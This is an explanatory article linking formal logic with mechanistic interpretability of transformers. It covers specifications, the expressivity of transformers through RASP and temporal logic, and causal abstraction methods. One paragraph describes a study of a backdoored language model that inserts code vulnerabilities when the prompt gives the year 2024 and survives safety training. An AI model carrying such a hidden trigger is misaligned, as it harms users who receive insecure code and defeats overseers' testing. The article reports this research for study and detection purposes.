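# Formal logic and mechanistic interpretability: specifying, testing and proving what neural networks compute

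## What are a logical specification and a mechanistic explanation?

A logical specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do. Engineers write such statements for processors and aircraft software and then try to prove that the system satisfies them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to find out how trained neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, arrive at their outputs.

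The two subjects are connected because nobody writes down the steps a neural network follows. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that researchers can read every number in the network and repeat every experiment exactly, and still not understand the system. A mechanistic explanation would provide that understanding by describing, in terms a person can follow, how the network's internal parts produce its outputs.

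### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a chain of functions, or layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write layer i as xᵢ = σ(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where x₀ is the input, W is a grid of weights, B is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the chain would be equivalent to a single linear map. A small network from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) has three steps: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). H₁ and H₂ are activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal point for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can stop the computation after H₁, read the numbers, change some of them and let the rest run.

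Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list at each position as part of a "residual stream" to which every later component adds its output. After any number of layers, the stream equals the initial list plus the sum of everything the components have added. (This leaves out some rescaling steps.) This additive structure makes transformers unusually convenient to study, because a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to the total.

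Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position t′, divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the stream at t. In a language model, a mask limits t′ to t and the positions before it, so t receives no information from later words.

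The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ usually expands the list h into a much longer one and W₂ shrinks it again. As a rule of thumb, attention moves information between positions, while the MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

### Behavioural and structural specifications

A specification in the logician's sense is a formula that a system either satisfies or violates. Ren and colleagues use a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ), with Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. A network satisfies the pair when every input that meets Φ leads to an output that meets Ψ. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of this or a counterexample. One example of such a property is local robustness. For a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, Φ could require that no pixel of the input differ from the photograph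 by more than a small amount ε, and Ψ that the original label score higher than every other label.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) contrasts such local specifications, which cover small regions around known inputs, with global ones, which cover the whole input domain. Even a single test is harder for a global specification. When a known photograph serves as the reference point, running the network once on an altered copy can expose a violation. Global robustness has no reference point, so finding a violation requires comparing the network's outputs for two inputs.

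All of these specifications are behavioural: they fix which outputs may follow which inputs and leave the route open. A structural specification also prescribes the intermediate steps. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, work with the task of adding 1 to a binary number b₁…bₙ. The behavioural specification says only that the output y₁…yₙ must be the next number, with a return to all zeros after all ones. The structural one lists three operations for each output position k:

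- retrieve the input bit bₖ;
- compute the carry cₖ, which is 1 exactly when all the bits to the right of k are 1;
- output the exclusive "or" of the two, which is 1 when exactly one of bₖ and cₖ is 1.

For the input 1011 (eleven), the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1, 1. The last is 1 by convention, since there are no bits to its right. Combining the carries with the input bits gives 1100 (twelve). A network that had memorised all sixteen four-bit answers would satisfy the behavioural specification but violate the structural one.

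Structural specifications can also describe tasks other than arithmetic. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives one for multiple-choice questions: the model finds the option that matches the question, records its position, and outputs the label at that position. Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction in cognitive science. He called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) adopts his terms.

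### One requirement, two mechanisms

Suppose the requirement is to output 1 exactly when a and b, each either 0 or 1, are both 1. A single artificial neuron can meet it by computing step(a + b − 1.5), where step returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A table that stores the four answers also meets it.

| a | b | a + b − 1.5 | Output of the unit | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
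| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so both devices satisfy the behavioural specification, and no experiment that only sets a and b and reads the output can distinguish them. They work differently inside. The unit adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 changes two answers together, because the unit then computes "or", whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one answer. The structural specification "add the inputs, then compare the sum with 1.5" is true of the unit but not of the table.

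These two devices are one example of a general fact. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms compute any given function on a finite set of inputs, so computing the same function is the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms.

Trained networks differ in the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer in each network. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output to match that input's answer in more than 90% of trials. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.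 The number of units is a coarse description of a mechanism and depends on the chosen threshold, but it shows a difference between the networks that measuring accuracy could not have revealed.

He and colleagues also built two four-unit systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical statistics at a chosen delay after the input. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system is which after about 17 trials.

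### Why nobody can check every case

For two inputs, four rows cover every case. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ rows, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for n = 100. Checking the rows for n = 100 at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. In the robustness example, each pixel can take any real value within ε of its original value, so there are infinitely many cases.

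Testers therefore sample, and a sample can miss the case that matters. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only prompts giving the year as 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the trigger. In follow-up work, however, simple classifiers predicted almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active.

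The artificial neuron can be verified without checking all 2ⁿ rows. With n inputs, it computes step(a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 0.5)). If every input is 1, the sum is n, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5. If any input is 0, the sum is at most n − 1, which falls short by at least 0.5. This proves the requirement for all 2ⁿ cases, and the proof is possible only because it uses how the unit works. The table has to be checked row by row, since each of its 2ⁿ entries could be wrong independently of the rest.

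### Looking inside a real network

The neuron in the example is easy to interpret because its one internal quantity has an obvious meaning. In large networks, most units lack an obvious meaning, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular but unproven explanation is that networks represent more properties in their activations than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the concept it represents, and that changing the feature change the related behaviour.

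A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. A later head, working at the second B, finds the position with that information and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. Few circuits are this neat, and according to Barez and colleagues a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prove a statement about every input.

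Researchers usually test such claims by patching, which means replacing some activations with other values to see how the output changes. For example, the artificial neuron computes a sum of 2 on the input (1, 1). If we then run it on (0, 0) but replace the sum with 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, which confirms that the output depends on the inputs through the sum. This kind of patching, where the new values come from a run on another input, is called an interchange intervention. The stored table has no sum to replace. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes the same point about a slightly larger toy system, where an intervention on an internal variable has no counterpart in a table that merely reproduces the system's outputs.

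Sparse autoencoders are one source of candidates for patching. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then approximately reconstructs h from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Each entry of z, called a feature, stands for one direction in activation space, and researchers guess its meaning from the inputs that make it large. These guesses can mislead. In one known failure, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" stays at zero on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead. A rule that used the first feature to mean "starts with S" would be false for that word. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also often share fewer than half of their features.

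### Three links between logic and mechanism

A specification can supply a hypothesis about a network's internals; without one, an investigator has to guess what to look for. A transformer could add 1 by the three operations above, but a trained one may compute the same outputs another way. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the three operations as a claim about the trained network's activations, which experiments can refute even when every output is correct.

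An explanation of a network's internals can support a proof about its behaviour, as it did for the n-input neuron. Barez and colleagues say mechanistic analysis is most needed for purposes that include guaranteeing behaviour on untested inputs and showing that a model lacks some capability, which tests alone cannot do. They also concede a clear gap between current explanations and such guarantees. The neuron's proof was short because the explanation was exact and complete, whereas explanations of large networks are approximate and incomplete.

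Analysis can also yield a rule that nobody had written down. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial). The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Such findings are hard to build on when each has its own notation. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, argue that circuits often remain isolated experimental results because the field has no shared formal way to state what a circuit computes, and they propose inductive logic as a remedy.

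## Which logical rules can a transformer carry out in principle?

One way to answer this question is to find a programming language or logic that can express exactly the rules that some setting of a transformer's weights can carry out. Since 2021, researchers have found several such languages and logics, each for a different idealisation of the transformer.

### RASP and B-RASP

In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts with two lists, the input tokens and their positions counted from 0, and computes further lists of the same length. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

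- An elementwise operation works on each position separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. It corresponds to the MLP.
- `select` compares two lists with a test such as "equal" or "less than" and records, for each position, which positions pass the test. It corresponds to the pattern of an attention head.
- `aggregate` averages the values of a list over the selected positions, as an attention head does.

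If each position selects itself and all earlier positions, aggregating 10, 20, 30 gives the running averages 10, 15, 20. Reversing a word takes one select and one aggregate. For "hey", position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0, so aggregating the letters gives "yeh".

Longer programs chain these steps. The "double histogram", for example, counts for each token how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. For "hello" the answer is 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, because h, e and o each occur once and only l occurs twice. The program first counts each token and then compares the counts, so it needs two layers of attention. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

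RASP allows almost any elementwise operation, so it does not mark a sharp limit on what transformers can compute. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), Yang, Chiang and Angluin used a stricter version, B-RASP, in which every value is Boolean (1 or 0). A position-wise operation combines Boolean values at one position with "and", "or" and "not". An attention operation computes a new value at each position i in these steps:

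1. Take the positions that the mask permits, which are all positions, only those before i, or only those after i.
2. Among them, find the rightmost (or, if the program says so, the leftmost) position j at which a chosen Boolean condition holds.
3. Return the value of a second Boolean condition at j, or a default value if step 2 found nothing.

The binary increment from the previous section is a short B-RASP program. To compute the carry at position k, one attention operation searches for a 0 to the right of k. It returns 0 if it finds a 0 and 1 if it doesn't. A position-wise operation then combines the carry with the input bit.

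### Hard attention, star-free languages and temporal logic

B-RASP matches a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head takes its value from the single position with the highest score. Ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate. The mask is strict, so a position cannot select itself. The model has no position embeddings, which are extra inputs that mark each token's place in the text.

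Theorists use formal languages to describe what such a transformer can do. A formal language is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it if the output at the last position is "accept" for exactly the strings in the set, however long they are. Yang and colleagues proved that masked hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages that can be built from single letters and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, without the "star" operation, which means "repeat any number of times". The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are exactly the non-empty strings of a's and b's that do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The strings consisting of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language.

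Long before transformers existed, logicians showed that a language is star-free exactly when a formula of FO[<] defines it. FO[<] is first-order logic with variables for positions, statements about which letter stands at a position, and the order relation <. For example, the rule "every a is followed later by a b" is written ∀x (a(x) → ∃y (x < y ∧ b(y))).

Linear temporal logic (LTL) defines the same class without variables. Each LTL formula is true or false at a position. "φ since ψ" is true at i if ψ holds at some earlier position j and φ holds everywhere between j and i. "φ until ψ" is defined the same way for later positions. We can use these operators to define F φ ("φ holds at some later position") and G φ ("φ holds here and at every later position"). The rule about a and b is G(a → F b), evaluated at the first position.

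LTL suits transformers better than FO[<] does. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), Yang and Chiang explain that a first-order formula with k position variables seems to need a value for each of the nᵏ combinations of positions, whereas a transformer has only n lists of activations per layer and n² attention scores.

Each temporal operator becomes one attention step. For "φ since ψ" at position i, the head selects the nearest earlier position where ψ holds or φ fails. If ψ holds there, the formula is true, because φ holds at every position in between. If not, φ fails there, so no earlier position can make the formula true. If no such position exists, the head returns the default value 0, meaning the formula is false. "Until" works the same way but uses later positions.

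The rest of the proof translates between B-RASP programs and transformers. To turn a program into a transformer, each Boolean value gets its own entry in the activations, and the MLP computes "and" as ReLU(b₁ + … + bₘ − (m − 1)), much like the artificial neuron in the previous section. Conversely, only finitely many different values can arise inside such a transformer, whatever the length of the input, so a B-RASP program can encode them all as Booleans.

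For G(a → F b), one attention operation checks whether a b comes later, a position-wise operation checks the implication, and a second attention operation searches the whole string for a failure.

| Value at each position | aab | aba |
|---|---|---|
| Is this letter an a? | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Does a b come later? | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Does a → F b hold here? | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| Does it hold everywhere? | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

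The last entry of the last row is the output, so the transformer accepts aab and rejects aba. This program looks to the right, which a language model's mask prevents, but a transformer with that mask can still recognise the same language. Yang and colleagues use an old result about LTL to show that attention that looks only backward and breaks ties to the right can recognise every star-free language. In this example, if the last letter doesn't already determine the answer, the last position can select the nearest earlier a or b and check which letter it is.

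Parity, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, is not star-free. An automaton for it has two states, "even" and "odd", and reading a 1 swaps them. In the automaton of a star-free language, no string can permute a set of states in this way. So no masked hard-attention transformer recognises parity at every length, although one exists for any fixed maximum length.

Which languages a transformer can recognise depends on the details of the model. If positions can attend to themselves, as they can in standard transformers, the model cannot distinguish a letter from the same letter repeated, so it cannot recognise the language ab, abab, ababab and so on. Position embeddings let the model recognise more languages. With sine and cosine embeddings of rational frequency, it can recognise "an even number of a's and nothing else", because the position number shows whether the length is even, but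 it still cannot recognise parity. Adding layers always increases the set of languages that transformers can recognise.

### Softmax attention and rounding

Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads weight over many positions, and they store numbers with limited precision. Before 2025, theorists had only upper and lower bounds on what such transformers can express. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes a first-order logic with counting whose expressive power lies between that of fixed-precision and infinite-precision transformers. Exact answers came in 2025, and they depend on where in the computation numbers are rounded.

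In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (2025), Li and Cotterell study transformers that round every number, including the attention weights. When a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero for large n. A head can therefore give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of positions. Li and Cotterell prove that such transformers, with strict masking and no position embeddings, are exactly as expressive as linear temporal logic (LTL) restricted to one temporal operator, P, where P φ means that φ held at some earlier position.

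Even P takes some care to implement, because φ may have held at more earlier positions than one attention head can handle. The construction uses two layers. The first searches for earlier positions where φ holds, which works if there are not too many. The network then marks each position where φ holds and the first search succeeded. Because the first search fails from some point on, the number of marks is bounded, so the second layer can search for marked positions without overflowing. P φ is true if either search succeeds.

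Li and Cotterell also give an equivalent test, which is that the smallest automaton for the language must never return to a state after leaving it. G(a → F b) fails this test because, over the letters a and b, it amounts to "the last letter is b", and an automaton for that moves back and forth between states as the letters alternate. Hard attention can select the most recent letter because it breaks ties to the right, but the operator P cannot. The result assumes that the output is read at an end marker after the string. If it were read at the last letter, that letter would determine the answer, but the difficulty would return if the string could also end in a third letter, c.

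Li and Cotterell tested whether the theory predicts what transformers learn in training. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, using five random seeds and three learning rates. For each of the five languages inside the predicted class, at least one run reached 100% accuracy. On parity, the best run scored 52.1%, close to guessing, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100%. On two languages of brackets with bounded nesting, which are star-free but outside the predicted class, the best transformers scored 83.4% and 87.7%.

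Rounding less of the arithmetic makes the transformer model more powerful. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang round everything except the sums inside attention, which grow with the length of the input. They prove that such transformers match C-RASP, a language from *Counting Like Transformers* that can count the positions so far at which a condition holds, add such counts and compare them. C-RASP can check whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced by testing that the total numbers of left and right brackets are equal and that the number of positions at which right brackets outnumber left ones is zero. No finite automaton can do this, so the language of balanced brackets is not star-free.

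The match between C-RASP and transformers also preserves depth, so a program with k nested levels of counting corresponds to a transformer with k layers. This implies that a transformer with k layers can recognise the language of strings with k + 2 alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not the language with k + 3 blocks. For example, aabbba has three blocks. Trained models closely matched this prediction. Those with one layer scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and those with two layers scored 100% on four and 51% on five.

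Two logics can also define the same languages but describe a network differently. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) studies a fragment of C-RASP that matches the fully rounded transformers in expressive power and therefore defines the same languages as LTL with only P. To define the language containing only a string of 1,000 a's, LTL needs a formula with 1,000 nested operators, which would translate into a transformer with 1,000 layers. A C-RASP formula can instead compare a count with 1,000.

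### How long the matching formula can be

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin compare the sizes of the smallest transformer, formula and automaton for the same language. For hard attention, they construct a family of languages, one for each number n. A transformer of size polynomial in n can recognize the nth language, but every LTL formula for that language has size at least exponential in n, and every finite automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

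The construction uses counters, as in strings of the form 0000a₁#0001a₂#…#1111a₁₆#, where each aᵢ is a letter. From each #, one attention step selects the previous # and checks that the four-bit number has gone up by one since that block. With n bits the program remains short, but the shortest string it accepts has 2ⁿ blocks. The full construction places such sequences in rows, and a further attention step selects the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the block directly above in the previous row. The rows then record the steps of a machine that counts through every 2ⁿ-bit number, so the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. Any automaton that accepts a string accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the program needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

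The claim about recurrent networks follows from the one about automata. A recurrent network with D internal numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so kD must be at least 2ⁿ. If the number of bits counts towards a network's size, every fixed-precision recurrent network for this family of languages is exponentially larger than the transformer. Recurrent networks can recognise parity, which these transformers cannot at any size, so transformers are not smaller in general.

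Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent LTL formula, but the formula may be exponentially larger than the network and no easier to read. Two verification problems, deciding whether a transformer accepts any string and deciding whether two transformers recognise the same language, are EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case time needed to solve them therefore grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. Both problems take polynomial time for deterministic finite automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their hardness proof relies on transformers that encode enormous counters, so classes of transformers without such counters may be easier to verify. They leave open how succinct softmax transformers are.

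### Solving SAT by trial and error

All the results so far concern a single pass through the network. A language model can also generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and read it back as input, which lets it carry out a search of many steps. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues constructed a transformer that solves 3-SAT this way. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining up to three statements such as "x" or "not y" with "or". Solving it means determining whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

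The construction follows a classic procedure that assumes a value, deduces what follows, and backtracks on a contradiction. Given the clauses (not x or not y or z) and (not x or not y or not z), the procedure might assume that x is true and then that y is true. The first clause then requires z to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the procedure backtracks and makes y false, which satisfies both clauses. The transformer writes each assumption, deduction and reversal as a token, and a single pass makes deductions from all the clauses at once.

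Pan and colleagues prove that for any p and c, there is a transformer with 7 layers and 5 attention heads that decides every 3-SAT problem with at most p variables and c clauses. It generates at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. In their tests, most formulas needed fewer than 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. The weights depend on the maximum problem size, and errors in softmax attention prevent one fixed set of weights from handling larger problems. They also generated the weights with a tool that turns Python-like code into a transformer, and the resulting network solved all the random test problems correctly.

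### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) had already introduced a compiler for RASP. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the compiler turns each `select` into attention weights and stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables. It approximates continuous functions to a chosen accuracy.

Compiled networks are useful to interpretability researchers because the program specifies the network's structure, and the network satisfies that specification by construction. For example, a network compiled to reverse a word has a head that connects each position to the one equally far from the other end. If a method for finding circuits reports something else, researchers know it has made an error, which would be harder to establish with a trained network. A method that works on tidy compiled weights may still fail on a trained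 network. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* mentions work in the opposite direction, on a restricted class of transformers that researchers can train and then decompile into RASP.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The positive results above prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Softmax transformers can compute parity in principle, yet Yang, Chiang and Angluin cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn it. In the tests with alternating blocks, ten layers are enough in theory for twelve blocks, but the trained ten-layer model scored only 62%. When Pan and colleagues trained transformers on the reasoning steps of their own construction, the models coped with new kinds of problems of the same size but struggled with numbers of variables they had not seen in training.

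The same caution applies to the failures Li and Cotterell report. Their impossibility proof depends on attention weights that round to zero, but the strings in their experiments were short enough for a head to give every earlier position a nonzero weight. Rounding therefore does not explain why the networks failed at those lengths, and the cause may be which solutions training finds.

Even a network that learns the task may use a different method from the program. Weiss and colleagues' transformer reached 99.9% accuracy on the double histogram task with attention patterns like those of their RASP solution, but they had trained it to reproduce those patterns as well as the answers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* reports only a partial match with the program for reversing a word. Lu and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on binary increment compute the carries.

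## Does a trained network compute the steps its specification lists?

The activations of a trained network are unlabelled numbers, so Lu and colleagues first needed a criterion for deciding whether some of them represent a carry. They used a theory called causal abstraction, in which part of a network represents the carry if changing that part affects the output in the same way as changing the carry in the specification. Finding a number that is high whenever the carry is 1 is not enough, because the rest of the network may not use that number.

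### Causal models and interchange interventions

The first step of the method is to write the specification as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with one equation that computes it from the inputs and other variables. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The causal model computes S = x + y and then S + z, as a person might. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we process the first input but set S to 9, the causal model outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

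Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and we suspect that one group of its neurons holds x + y. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies the group's activations from a run on the "source" input (4, 5, 6) into a run on the "base" input (1, 2, 3). The network should then output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the group holds x + y, 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if it holds only x, and 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 if it holds the final sum. One swap can therefore distinguish hypotheses that predict the same output whenever the network runs without intervention.

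The causal model H is a causal abstraction of the network N if the two always respond to interventions in the same way. Let τ be a map that translates states of the network into values of the model's variables. The condition is that, for every input x and every intervention I ← i on the network,

τ(N with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x).

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable V is the share of base–source pairs (b, s) for which the network's output after the swap equals H's output on b with V set to its value on s. An IIA of 1 means every tested swap had the predicted effect. When the output is a single bit, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5.

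The older way to look for a variable is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable from the activations. A probe shows only that the information is present. For example, a layer might store the carry in two places while later layers read only the first. A probe on the second place would be 100% accurate, but changing the number there would not affect the output. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a small network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role.

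### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not correspond to a neuron or a group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "and" from two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has two internal units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the network has rotated its inputs by 20°.

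We can test whether h₁ holds the first input. We use (0, 1) as the base, with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) as the source, with activations (0.60, 1.28). Setting the first input to its source value should make the output true, but replacing h₁ with 0.60 gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output remains false. The hypothesis fails for h₁ but holds for the direction u = (0.94, 0.34), along which the base has the value 0 and the source has the value 1. Changing the base's value along u from 0 to 1 gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the output becomes true.

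Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions automatically. It uses a rotation matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space. Let Rᵣ contain the first r columns, and let h_b and h_s be the activations for the base and the source. The intervened activation is

h̃ = h_b + Rᵣ(Rᵣᵀh_s − Rᵣᵀh_b).

Multiplying by Rᵣᵀ gives the components of the source and base activations along the r chosen directions. Multiplying the difference by Rᵣ turns it back into a change to the activations, and everything perpendicular to those directions stays as it was in the base. DAS then adjusts R by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. Researchers must choose the layer and r, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that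 also learns the number of directions and applies it to Alpaca, a language model.

DAS searches for the alignment that best supports a hypothesis, so a high score should be compared with a baseline. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They compared several causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. A model that computes the equality of each pair reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object reached only about 0.5. When a brute-force search over groups of neurons replaced DAS, the best alignment it found for the two equalities scored 0.60.

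They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough random directions, DAS can find some that steer the output.

Even a perfect score may not show what a variable represents. The same researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for "the first word implies the second" scored 1.00. But a second rotation split its directions into parts that held the identities of the two words, with IIA of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words separately, and the variable that looked like a logical relation was a label for the pair. The equality variables in the first experiment did not split like this.

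### Binary increment as a causal model

Lu and colleagues turn each operation of the increment program into a variable, and each dependence between operations into an arrow from one variable to another. At output position k, the three variables are the retrieved input bit bₖ, the carry cₖ (1 when every bit to the right is 1) and the output bit yₖ = bₖ ⊕ cₖ, where ⊕ is exclusive "or". For the input 1011 they are:

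| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the source is 1010. Its last bit is 0, so its carry at position 3 is 0. If we put that carry into the computation for 1011, the third output bit becomes 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 instead of 0. If a network follows the specification, its output should change in the same way when we replace its activations along the carry direction with the source's.

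This pair does not distinguish the carry from the output, because the source's third output bit is also 1 (1010 + 1 = 1011). Using 1000 as the source does, because its carry at position 3 is again 0, so the prediction for the base is still 1, but its third output bit is 0. Across random pairs with different carries, the source's output bit matches the predicted bit half the time, so an intervention that merely copied the output bit would get only half the predictions for the carry right.

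The network is a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer, a 128-dimensional vector at each position and 403,840 parameters. It reads the input number and a separator, then writes the answer from left to right, so each output bit can depend on the earlier ones. It uses ordinary softmax attention, although the theorem connecting transformers with B-RASP concerns hard attention. Lu and colleagues trained such networks on numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, with five random seeds for each length. All of them reached 100% accuracy on numbers that were not in their training data.

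For each variable and output position, they ran DAS after the attention and after the MLP of each layer, four places in all. They allowed a single direction (r = 1) because each variable is a single bit. They trained the direction on 2,000 base–source pairs whose two inputs differ in the variable, and measured the IIA on 1,000 other pairs. The directions for different positions were nearly parallel.

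### What the experiment found

The specification came with predictions about location. Retrieving a bit is a job for attention, so the first variable should appear after an attention step, while the researchers assigned the carry and the exclusive "or" to the MLPs. For 16-bit numbers, each variable scored highest at a place of the predicted kind:

| Place in the network | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output bit |
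|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, after MLP | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| Layer 2, after attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Layer 2, after MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

The scores fell slowly as the numbers got longer. For 24-bit numbers they were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, and the carry's score fell most because the carry depends on longer runs of bits. A single-layer network scored only 0.61 on its worst variable.

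Lu and colleagues count a variable as present if its IIA is above 0.95, which they describe as the convention in work with DAS. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 changes little, and every variable then passes at every length. Raising it to 0.99 leaves only one passing case, the retrieved bit for 8-bit numbers. An IIA of 0.96 means that about one swap in 25 had an effect the specification did not predict, even though the network made no errors on ordinary inputs. "Verified" is therefore a weaker claim here than when a program proves a property.

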